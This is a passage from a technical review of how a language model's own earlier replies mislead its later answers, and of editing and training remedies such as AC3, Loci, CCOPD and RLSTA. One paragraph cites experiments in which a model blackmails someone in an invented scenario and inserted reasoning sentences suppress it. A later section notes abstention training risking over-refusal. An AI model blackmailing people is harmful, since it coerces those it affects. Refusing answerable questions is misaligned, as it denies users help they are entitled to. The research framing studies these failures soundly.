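Restoring a saved state doesn't always reproduce the original run's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a set of simulated tasks, using a fixed program in place of a model so that the agent itself added no randomness. Tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The restored copies had the same hashes (digital fingerprints) as the saved states, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 at the 20% rate.

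The snapshot didn't record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so tool calls in the restored copies failed at different points than in the original run. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing only copies would have missed the fault. Comparing final grades would have missed it too, because the program retried failed calls and finished with the same grade every time. Once the snapshot included that position, every copy matched the original run.

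Commercial models may not allow exact replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same text and random seed, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but it suggests that testers should compare how often each answer appears over many runs, as in the bridge example, and include runs of the unedited conversation.

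### Asking another model to find the cause

Running all these conditions is expensive, so researchers often give a failed transcript to a language model and ask it what went wrong. In their work on contextual inertia, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o sort failures in multi-turn conversations into three groups:

- misleading context, where the earlier replies looked correct but made later information confusing;
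- propagated error, where an earlier reply was wrong and the model carried the error forward;
- local reasoning failure, where the earlier replies were good and the model made a new mistake in the last turn.

The 70–90% figure for errors that came from earlier replies combines the first two groups. In a further test with GPT-5-mini and o3, it was over 70%. Chen and colleagues used only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given everything in one message. This excludes most problems that the model couldn't do, but it doesn't establish what caused the remaining failures, because splitting a problem over several turns also changes the length and format of the conversation.

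A transcript can be convincing evidence of copying when the repeated error is unusual. In one example, a user asks what John's physical therapy costs. He went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time, at $125 an hour, which comes to $3,000. In an earlier reply, the model had assumed that insurance would pay 80%, and its final answer was $600. The user never mentioned insurance, so the model was unlikely to arrive at 80% again by chance. The same reasoning applies to the bridge example, where the model answers 1934 only 1% of the time when that answer hasn't been planted.

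A judge reading transcripts might overcount copies when the planted answer is a mistake the model often makes anyway. If the model answered 1934 in 20% of runs with neutral replies and 30% with 1934 planted, the copying rate would be 10 percentage points. But the judge would see the year repeated in all 30% and might count them all as copies, because a single transcript doesn't show how often the model gives that answer without the planted reply.

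Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested how well judges find a known cause. They used 311 runs of a game-playing agent from an existing benchmark. The benchmark's makers had inserted an error at one of 30 steps in each run. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the right step in 56–59% of runs. A rule that picked the last step with any written reasoning was right in 99.7% of runs, because the insertion method had left the later steps without reasoning. A judge could therefore get an excellent score on this test without working out what went wrong.

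Performance on inserted errors can also be a poor predictor of performance on natural ones. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time located 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both methods scored 50.3% overall on the released mix of errors, but a different mix would have put one of them ahead.

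Using several judges doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each named the step responsible for failure in 1,496 agent runs. They were unanimous on 766, or 51%, and people settled 384 where the votes gave no consensus. Even unanimous judges can be wrong, since they could all pick the same conspicuous mistake when something else caused the failure. GPT-4o had an easier task in the contextual inertia study, choosing among three groups rather than 30 steps, so these results don't give an error rate for it. But they are a reason to treat 70–90% as a hypothesis that could be tested by removing or correcting the replies.

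### Rerun the failures without changing them

Testers often collect failed conversations, edit the history, and report how many now succeed. This overstates the benefit of the edit, because some of the failures would have succeeded on a rerun anyway. In the worked example, the model is right in 61% of runs with 1934 planted. If each run is independent, 61% of the failures will succeed when rerun unchanged. With neutral replies, 90% succeed, so the edit's real gain is 29 percentage points.

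Every edited rerun therefore needs an unedited rerun for comparison, even when researchers choose the conversations before seeing any edited results. Li and colleagues chose theirs this way, picking 237 of 977 eligible conversations for their edits to single replies, but all of them had qualified by going badly once.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable token each time, reduces variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Li and colleagues used this setting, yet only 43 of the 60 edits they repeated had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

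Small changes in wording can also alter answers. Kumaran and colleagues used their runs with a hidden first answer and no recommendation as a baseline for such changes. The second message in these runs contained no new information about the question, so any change of answer came from random sampling or the slightly different wording. If the effect in another condition is no larger, it could have the same causes.

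### Replies the model would not have written

A planted reply may fail to influence a model because the model would never have written it. The test would then underestimate how often the model copies its real replies.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbusters, and then inserted an earlier assistant reply that argued for the opposite. When asked for one final choice, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of trials without identifying the reply as not its own. Across three ways of planting text, it detected the planted text only 9–35% of the time when asked, so a tester can't rely on the model to point it out.

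A mismatch in style mainly made models more likely to recognise that a reply wasn't their own, while a mismatch in preference mainly made them more likely to abandon it. The test questions were about taste, and a model may be less likely to abandon a false date that it can't recognise as false. Matching the model's style is still a sensible precaution.

Models also process their own text differently from other models' text, even when nothing seems wrong with the other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading the other four models' replies. The difference was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent at about two billion. This doesn't show that the final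 answers would differ, but a tester who plants another model's reply changes who wrote the reply as well as the date in it.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into a model's reasoning to discourage it from blackmailing someone in an invented scenario. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had almost no effect. When the researchers instead let the model generate many continuations and chose those with the intended meaning, some kinds of sentence eliminated the blackmail.

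A tester can get a natural wrong reply about the bridge by giving the model a version of the passage with the year 1934 and asking when the bridge opened. The tester then puts that reply into the conversation with the 1931 passage. The reply is in the model's own words, and the altered passage supported it. The tester can produce the replies for 1940 and 1931 the same way, so that the versions differ as little as possible.

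### Users and scoring

If the user has repeated the year from the original reply, the planted error is also in the user's messages. Replacing only the assistant's reply then leaves 1934 in the conversation, where the model can still copy it. Searching the whole transcript for 1934 will find such cases.

Removing the user's question creates a different problem, because the test no longer uses the conversation that took place. Li and colleagues kept every user message unchanged, so their results measure the effect of a reply when the user's later messages stay the same. They acknowledge that real users might have responded differently to different replies. In real use, the total effect could be larger if users repeat the model's mistakes, or smaller if they notice and correct them. Measuring the total effect would require new conversations with people, or at least with a simulated user who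 can react.

A judge that scores the answers may also be influenced by the history. If 1934 appears in both an earlier reply and the final answer, the repetition might make the year seem right. Xu and Gao found that removing the agent's written reasoning lowered the accuracy of all three judges by 42–46 points, so judges rely heavily on the agent's own account. But they don't follow all the text they are given, since adding text after the error that resembled the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by only 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

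The safest way to score the bridge example is to have a program compare the final year with the one in the passage. The final question asks for the year only, because if the model writes "1931, not 1934 as I said before", a search for 1934 would count a successful correction as a copy. Where a question needs a judge, the judge should see the passage, the question and the final answer, but not the earlier replies.

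## Changing the history the model sees

When an earlier reply leads the model to depart from the passage, the most direct remedy is to change what the model reads. This works even when the user or developer can't retrain the model. The options below differ in how much of the conversation they discard, and one can discard the passage itself.

| What the model reads | The passage (1931) | The earlier reply (1934) |
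|---|---|---|
| One new message with everything the user has supplied | Kept | Gone |
| The user's messages, without the replies | Kept | Gone |
| The user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | Kept | Probably survives in the summary |
| Only the last exchange and the new question | Lost if the user supplied it earlier | Kept if it was the latest reply |
| All the replies or none, chosen at each turn | Kept | Depends on the choice |

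Keeping only the last exchange is the riskiest option for the bridge question because it could leave the model with the wrong year and no passage to correct it.

### Fresh starts, dropped replies and instructions

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies with Qwen3-8B on the split maths problems. In two of them, a second model read the finished conversation and rewrote it as a single request. Two others kept the history and only added an instruction.

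| What Qwen3-8B received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Split conversation | 65.9 |
| Split conversation, with an instruction to wait | 67.0 |
| Single request written by Qwen3-4B | 68.0 |
| Split conversation, with an instruction to reset | 72.8 |
| Single request written by Qwen3-8B | 79.6 |
| Split conversation, with neutral replacement | 80.6 |
| Joined prompt | 87.4 |
| Full prompt | 90.2 |

Joining the user's pieces in one message recovered almost 90% of the loss, and neutral replacement recovered 60%. Both remedies suit these problems unusually well because the user's messages always contain everything needed for the answer. On other tasks, removing every reply can do more harm than good, as Li and colleagues found with code.

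The reset instruction asked the model to state the current goal in one sentence before every response. The wait instruction asked it to check whether it had all the necessary information and to give its final answer only once it did. Neither removed anything from the history. A model that followed the wait instruction perfectly would never have answered too early. The gain was only about one point, which suggests that the model often misjudged whether it had all the information or was misled by something other than an early answer.

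Both instructions also make the model write more text that it will read later, so a wrong statement of the goal at the second turn is still in the history at the fifth. Lin and colleagues had trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to rely less on earlier replies. The instructions lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 79.6% with the reset instruction and 77.7% with the wait instruction, and they suggest that carried-over errors like this are one reason.

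### Summaries and a filter

Of the reduced histories that Huang and colleagues tested, one-sentence summaries worked best in real conversations, which often depend on earlier replies. A history of summaries and a history with only the last exchange each took up about an eighth of the space of a full history. Models tended to go over what they had already written when the history included their full replies. Summaries made the median response about 25% shorter.

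Some of these conversations resembled the bridge example. In one, a user pasted in a reading passage and later asked about its influences. The model needed the passage to answer but none of its own earlier replies, so dropping them would not have made the answer worse.

Huang and colleagues' filter decides at each turn whether to keep all the replies or none. They trained a classifier, a small model that sorts cases into two groups, to predict whether the GPT-5 judge would prefer the response written with the full history. It uses the kind of request, the length of the conversation and numerical representations of the text. The filter then subtracts a charge for length:

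S = P(full history preferred) − λ × (length of the replies so far / average length)

The filter keeps the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold. A larger λ penalizes tokens more heavily, so the filter is more likely to drop long histories. Some settings of λ and the threshold kept over 99% of GPT-5.2's full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens.

That saving is modest, and at those settings the filter did not improve the responses. It was also trained to predict a judge's preferences, not to find replies that contradict the evidence. The filter worked with the other three models too, which suggests that the need for earlier replies depends mainly on the conversation. The model probably matters as well, since DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its earlier replies in Li and colleagues' experiments.

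### Rebuilding the task from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management* describes a system called AC3 that rebuilds the task instead of trimming the conversation. Before the assistant replies, a second model, the analyser, writes a specification of the task from the user's messages alone. It then compares the assistant's earlier replies with the specification and lists what they got right and wrong. If the analyser finds a problem, the main version of AC3 replaces the conversation with the specification, the work judged correct and the user's latest message.

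Many of the tests used problems chosen because the model had failed them with the full history, which exaggerates the benefit of any change. A fairer test used all 107 split database tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant.

| What the model received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Full history, condensed by a model told to preserve its content | 53.3 |
| Full history | 56.1 |
| Joined prompt | 63.6 |
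| User's messages without the replies | 69.2 |
| Specification rebuilt by AC3 | 75.7 |

On 100 coding tasks, AC3 raised accuracy from 83% to 92%. The evidence is weaker for maths, where the analyser seems to have helped by solving the problems itself. In a larger set of runs, 47% of its outputs on maths problems already contained the answer, and AC3 brought no gain on the rest.

AC3 also did better than removing the assistant's replies when the task involved tools. In the telecom support test, where removing all assistant messages gave a score of zero, the most cautious version of AC3 scored between 58% and 72%, depending on the model. Keeping the full history scored between 68% and 79%, so AC3 avoided the zero score but did not improve on the unedited history. In real conversations, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred AC3's responses to those written with the full history or without the replies.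 But three other judges, given one set of the same responses, preferred those written without the replies.

For anyone building such a system, the most useful finding is that the assistant's replies can mislead the analyser too. When the researchers included those replies in the input it used to write the specification, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths and from 53% to 11% on code, below the 60% and 16% achieved with the unedited history. Instructing the analyser to rely only on what the user had stated didn't restore accuracy to its earlier level. Each figure comes from one run on about 20 selected problems, but the drops are large. They also fit Lin and colleagues' result with Qwen3-4B, which read the whole conversation before rewriting it and hardly helped.

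The condensed history failed for a related reason. The summarizer was told to preserve content rather than look for errors, and it did not point out a mistake by the assistant in any of the 340 summaries. Huang and colleagues' summaries did well by a different standard, a judge's preference in ordinary chat, where shorter, more focused responses count in a summary's favour. For the bridge question, a faithful summary of the earlier reply would repeat the claim that the bridge opened in 1934.

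However, AC3 removes nearly all assistant text, not only the errors. When the researchers planted a false statement in a reply, AC3 removed it in 97.6% of cases, but it kept only five of the 66 natural stretches of assistant text they checked. The benefit comes from the rebuilt specification, so a fact that appears only in an earlier reply may be lost.

### Checking one interpretation at a time

A more precise approach is to find the specific misreading and leave the rest of the history unchanged. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, do this with a method called Loci. Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", so every flight it then proposes is wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant can tell that there is a mistake, but not which recorded requirement caused it.

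Loci considers each goal the user might have and asks which recorded requirements would rule it out. The probability that requirement i is wrong is

c_i = Σ b(x), summed over every goal x that requirement i rules out

where b(x) is the estimated probability, after the rejection, that x is what the user wants. If the highest c_i is low, Loci keeps everything. If it is high, Loci deletes that requirement, and in between it asks the user to confirm it.

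The researchers tested this on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B misread some answers on its own. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more questions, checks and guesses to reach the right answer, while starting again needed 41.8. But the restart also discarded the user's answers, so it was much harsher than putting them all in a new message. In a test with hotel bookings and similar requests, where asking again took little effort, the figures were closer, at 2.6 for Loci and 3.2 for starting again.

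Llama was worse than Loci at locating its own misreadings. When both could only ask the user to confirm a suspected misreading, Loci needed 41% fewer steps than Llama. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever led the model to misread an answer may also affect its diagnosis. But Loci needs a complete list of possible goals, which exists for flights in a database but not for most conversations.

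### Checking a draft without seeing it

The idea of hiding a draft from whoever checks it is older than these systems. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B write a draft, list questions to test the draft's claims, answer them, and then write a final version. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" with Chicago, so it leaves her out of the final version.

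In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in its context. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.

| Task and measure | No checking | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: claims supported by sources (%) | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories: share of items correct | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
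| Lists from Wikidata: share of items correct | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Questions with several answers: F1, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The factored version did better on all four tasks, though mostly by a small margin, and each kind of list had only about 55 questions. On the Wikidata lists, the best score, 0.36, came from an intermediate version that answered all the questions together but without the draft, so hiding the draft may matter more than separating the questions. For biographies, a further step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4, a larger gain than the one from hiding the draft.

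The wording of the checking questions also made a difference. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version scored 0.19 with yes-or-no questions and 0.22 with open ones. A question such as "Did the bridge open in 1934?" repeats the doubtful claim to the model, and Dhuliawala and colleagues saw examples of ChatGPT agreeing with such claims whether or not they were true.

None of these tests supplied a passage, so the model could check its answers from memory only against that same memory. The check should be easier with a passage in the separate prompt, but these tests don't show that.

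### Cleaning up a wrong draft

Developers may want to keep a failed attempt for its useful parts. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning wrong drafts before a model used them. In the first, the model revised the draft. In the second, it planned an approach without the draft, then used the plan to pick out the draft's correct and useful steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 132 hard science questions.

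| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |

Filtering recovered most or all of the loss here, while revision recovered much less. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the plan, which the model made before the draft could influence it. But on questions about what a piece of code does, GPT-OSS-20B did better with revised drafts (61.2%) than with filtered ones (49.7%). It scored 61.3% with no draft.

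Both methods at least double the compute needed for an answer. When a draft is known to be wrong, leaving it out (first column) takes less compute and usually worked about as well as cleaning it. Cleaning makes more sense when nobody knows whether the draft is right, because a correct draft usually helps.

### Stored interpretations

Systems that work over long periods can't keep every document or video in the context, so they store notes. Those notes are inherited state too, and their form affects how much they influence the model. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Interpretations Persist*, using Qwen3.5-9B and videos that recorded where a person was looking. The model answered questions about early moments in a video, then later received three of its earlier records with a new question about the same video.

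The records took one of three forms. The first was the model's short answer. The second was a fluent interpretation, such as that the person was preparing to cut a tomato. The third listed separately what the model had observed (the person looked at a tomato), what it inferred, what was uncertain and what period the record covered. The researchers compared the model's answers with and without the records.

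| Form of the records | Right answers made wrong, when all three records came from wrong answers (%) | Wrong answers made right, when all three came from right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 7.3 | 41.5 |
| Fluent interpretation | 13.7 | 50.6 |
| Observation, inference and uncertainty kept apart | 6.0 | 47.9 |

Fluent interpretations amplified the history's effect whether the history was right or wrong. Separating observation from inference removed more than half of the harm from wrong history and reduced the benefit of right history by less than three points. A second model showed the same pattern, though its small loss of benefit could be due to chance. The third form differs from the second in both content and layout, so the experiment can't show which change caused the difference in results.

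Ding and colleagues then took 117 cases in which fluent records had changed the model's answer from right to wrong, and changed only the record most closely related to the new question. Correcting that record restored the right answer in 41.0% of cases, deleting it in 25.6%, and replacing it with neutral text of similar length in 11.1%. However, the corrections could draw on the true answer, which a working system wouldn't have.

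Even well-written records didn't always help. When the model had to recall an earlier scene, it was right 53.6% of the time with no records, 50.9% with the separated form and 43.1% with fluent interpretations.

### What to do when the passage is available

For a question like the one about the bridge, the passage can replace most of the history. The table lists steps that users and developers can take, with the closest tests of each. None of these tests used a text passage that contradicted an earlier reply about the same fact.

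| Step | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation with the passage and the complete question in one message | Yes, on split tasks, where the joined prompt recovered most of the loss | With long documents and follow-up questions |
| If the conversation has to continue, repeat the passage and the question in the latest message | Yes. Restating the facts recovered about half of the loss in split conversations, and restating the question beside new evidence worked very well with video | With a planted wrong answer about the same passage |
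| Ask an open question, without mentioning the doubtful answer | Yes, from memory only, with a small benefit | With a passage |
| Answer from the passage in a separate request, then compare the result with the earlier reply | In part. Factored checking helped without a passage | With a passage |
| When dropping replies, keep documents and tool results | Yes. Removing tool results gave a score of zero in the telecom test | Which other parts of a reply are worth keeping |
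| In stored notes, separate what the passage states from what the model inferred | Yes, with video | With text passages |

The fourth step would suit a developer whose users need the conversation to continue. The software would send the passage and the question "When did the bridge open, according to the passage?" in a request with no history. If the answer was 1931 but the conversation contained 1934, the assistant could give the new date and point out the correction.

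A follow-up such as "And how long had it taken to build?" wouldn't make sense on its own, so the software would first have to rewrite it as a complete question. The AC3 results suggest using only the user's messages for this where possible, because a model that also read the reply might write 1934 into the question.

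## Training models to answer from the evidence

Editing the history fixes only the conversation being edited. Training changes the model's parameters, so the model might answer from the evidence even with its wrong replies still in the context. Most of the methods below use the model's own behaviour on the full prompt as the target for its final answer in a split conversation. They can do this because a model that fails in the split conversation can often solve the same problem from the full prompt. This requires neither a stronger model nor human-written solutions.

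Chen and colleagues found evidence that models keep the ability to solve a problem when its prompt is split across a conversation. With one attempt at the final answer, accuracy was on average more than 20% lower than with the full prompt. When they counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the drop was under 7%. Extra attempts would narrow most gaps, but not by this much if the models could no longer solve the problems.

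### A frozen copy of the model as teacher

Lin and colleagues call their method canonical-context on-policy distillation (CCOPD). In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. Here both start as Qwen3-8B. The teacher stays fixed, and training changes only a small add-on to the student, about 0.5% of the model's size.

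The training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This is the average, over the tokens the first distribution would produce, of the log of how much more probable each token is under the first distribution than under the second:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)]

The procedure has four steps:

1. A program cuts a school maths problem into pieces, with the question first. Qwen3-8B plays both the user who reveals the pieces and the assistant who replies. The researchers keep a conversation only if every piece has come up, and they remove any reply after the user's last message.
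2. The student reads the conversation, including the earlier replies, and writes a final answer.
3. The teacher reads the full prompt and then the student's answer. At each token, it gives its own probabilities for what should come next, but it never writes an answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of that answer.

The quantity to minimise is

loss = (1/T) Σ_t D( student(· | h, y_<t) ‖ teacher(· | c, y_<t) )

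where h is the conversation, c is the full prompt, y_<t is the answer up to token t, and T is the answer's length.

In the bridge example, suppose the student, with its earlier reply in context, gives 1934 a probability of 0.6 and 1931 a probability of 0.4. The teacher, with only the passage and the question in context, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. If each year is treated as one token, the divergence is about 1.14. If the student's probability for 1934 drops to 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

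This is a reverse KL divergence because the student comes first in the formula. It mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to text that the teacher gives low probability, such as a guess carried over from an earlier reply. The forward version mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to the teacher's likely outputs. It worked slightly less well, scoring 79.0% on split maths problems, compared with 82.5% for the reverse version.

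Scoring the student's own answers gives it feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. If it starts to write that insurance pays 80% of a bill, the teacher, whose input doesn't mention insurance, gives those words a low probability, so the loss is high there.

Lin and colleagues train only the final answer because the student doesn't have all the facts before then. The teacher has the full prompt from the start, including details the user gives the student only later. Matching the teacher in earlier replies would teach the student to state facts it hasn't received, and would penalise sensible replies such as a request for a missing number.

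### Results on maths and other tasks

The main training run used 6,000 maths conversations. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training.

| Task | Full prompt, before | Full prompt, after | Split conversation, before | Split conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 90.2 | 90.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Function calls | 97.0 | 98.0 | 58.0 | 83.7 |
| Database queries | 88.0 | 85.1 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
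| Code | 70.4 | 75.5 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Table captions | 38.3 | 37.4 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

Training recovered about two-thirds of the loss on maths. The test had only 103 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 7 to 26 points. The small gain on summaries could be due to chance.

Part of the improvement on the other tasks may come from training on split conversations, whatever the method. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to reproduce correct written solutions after the same conversations, its maths score stayed at 65.9, but function calls rose to 84.7 and database queries to 68.3. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised maths to 74.8 but slightly lowered the average on the other tasks, while CCOPD improved both.

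A stronger teacher didn't help. Qwen3-14B solves 96.0% of the maths problems from the full prompt, but a student that learned from it solved only 69.9% in split conversations. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the two models may partly explain this result.

The maths gain was also smaller in the other trained models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.5% to 53.5%. Qwen3-4B rose from 55.2% to 56.9%, although its average on the other tasks rose from 29.1 to 45.0. In a reverse test, training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 conversations built from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, raised its maths score to 76.7%. The training therefore seems to teach something more general than how to do maths.

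The trained Qwen3-8B also resisted the planted errors that had misled the original model. It scored 89.3% when the wrong number came from the assistant and 88.3% when it was a hint in the user's message. The second result suggests that the model learned to work from the problem, not just to discount text labeled as the assistant's.

### Training the replies in between

A model trained with CCOPD can still make the same premature guesses. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the earlier replies, without revealing later facts. For a reply in the middle of a conversation, the teacher reads the user's messages up to that point but none of the assistant's, so it has the same information about the task as the student, without the student's guesses.

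Training Qwen2.5-7B separately on maths, function calls, database queries and code raised its average accuracy in split conversations from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on the full prompt barely changed (79.3% to 78.6%). Without the training of middle replies, the model reached 61.6% in split conversations, so most of the gain came from the rest of the method.

Deleting earlier replies was still a strong alternative to training for function calls. When Zheng and colleagues removed all the earlier replies from the untrained model's finished conversations, its accuracy on function calls rose from 16.8% to 54.5%. The trained model reached 46.8% with its replies in place. On maths, the trained model scored 82.5%, compared with 78.0% for the untrained model with its replies deleted. The two experiments were scored somewhat differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

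### Rewarding answers that fit the full prompt

Chen and colleagues use the full prompt to help set the rewards in reinforcement learning, a method they call reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA).

They first selected conversations in which the model was right less often than with the full prompt. This excluded problems the model couldn't solve either way and conversations that didn't lower its accuracy. They kept 500 conversations for each Qwen model.

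The model then writes eight final answers to each conversation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score, or reward, is

R = V + S/8

V is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. S is the anchor reward, which measures how likely the original model would have been to write this answer after reading the full prompt:

S = [ Π_t π(y_t | full prompt, y_<t) ]^(1/T)

S is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to the answer's T tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, S is about 0.87. If the middle one has a probability of 0.01 instead, S falls to 0.20. Taking the mean prevents long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

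The anchor adds at most an eighth of a point, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one. It should matter most when all eight answers are wrong, because a reward for correctness alone would score them all the same.

Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds facts one at a time. In the other, the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong values and then corrects them. The table gives accuracy on maths. "Correctness only" means reinforcement learning without the anchor.

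| Model | Facts added: before | Correctness only | RLSTA | Facts corrected: before | Correctness only | RLSTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Compared with the correctness reward alone, the anchor raised scores by four to eight points when users added facts. It raised them by at most two points when users corrected facts, and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by about one. Most of the improvement with corrections therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations.

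The trained models also improved on mixtures of the two patterns, though their training hadn't included any. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 56.8% to 79.4% when the user gave all the facts wrongly and then corrected them all, but only from 54.2% to 60.0% when each correction came straight after the wrong fact. Scores on maths problems given in a single message fell by less than 1% in the worst case.

Many real tasks have no answer that a program can check, so Chen and colleagues also tried the anchor without V. It worked about as well as the complete method, but they had used checked answers to select the conversations. Without that selection, the anchor alone only matched the correctness reward.

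Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLSTA for comparison and found a smaller gain on maths, from 70.5% to 77.0%. Their simulated user was different, and they gave every method the same short training budget. The results evidently depend on the set-up, so it isn't clear which method is best.

### Waiting until the facts are complete

Another approach is to keep the wrong answer out of the conversation history. If a user asks when the bridge opened but hasn't yet pasted in the passage, a model could reply with a request for the passage instead of answering 1934.

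*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) introduces RLAAR, a method that trains models to answer from the evidence. While the model lacks the facts needed to solve a question, it earns a reward of 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. Once it has all the facts, it earns a reward for a correct answer. Rewarding accuracy alone would encourage the model to attempt an answer at every turn, because abstaining would earn nothing.

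Chen and colleagues compared their results for Qwen2.5-7B with those published for RLAAR. The table gives the score in split conversations divided by the score with a single message, so 1 means no loss.

| Task | Untrained | RLAAR | RLSTA | RLSTA, with an instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Function calls | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Database queries | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
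| Code | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

RLAAR and RLSTA have similar averages. RLAAR does better on code and database queries, possibly because its training included code, while RLSTA's used only maths. Adding an instruction to abstain helped RLSTA most on database queries.

A model that learns to abstain may do so too often. To counter this, *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalizes the model for refusing a question that has an answer. For an unanswerable question, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing.

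In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) combine waiting with distillation. They first train a model on conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details and answers only at the end. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on split maths problems from 44.7% to 55.6%, well below the 71.5% it scored on the joined prompt. Models trained this way tended to hold back too much. In the second stage, they train the model on conversations containing replies it has just written, so that its probabilities match those it gives on the joined prompt. Accuracy then reached 71.7%.

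Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the two stages together brought accuracy in split conversations to 92–100% of the original model's accuracy on the joined prompt. The models also wrote up to a third less, because they no longer produced long solutions from incomplete facts. But the training lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the joined prompt from 60.2% to 52.6%.

Waiting can't remove a wrong answer that is already in the conversation. It also doesn't help when the user starts with a complete but incorrect set of facts, since nothing appears to be missing. Chen, Wu and Leskovec ran a small test in which the user stated false values and later corrected them. Their trained Llama model was about as accurate in this test as it was with a user who made no mistakes, but it had also gone through distillation, so waiting may have contributed little to this result.

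### Shorter histories and fresh starts

Wan and colleagues train agents by comparing two actions at each step of a task, one that the agent proposes after reading the whole history and one that it proposes after reading only the last few rounds. Where the two differ, training makes the short-history action more likely and the long-history action less likely, given the short history as input. The method assumes that the agent imitates its earlier responses more when it reads a long history, so nobody has to check which action was better.

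The table gives average scores on eight simulated tasks, including games, web shopping and household chores.

| What the agent reads | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| History cut to one round whenever it reaches twelve | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

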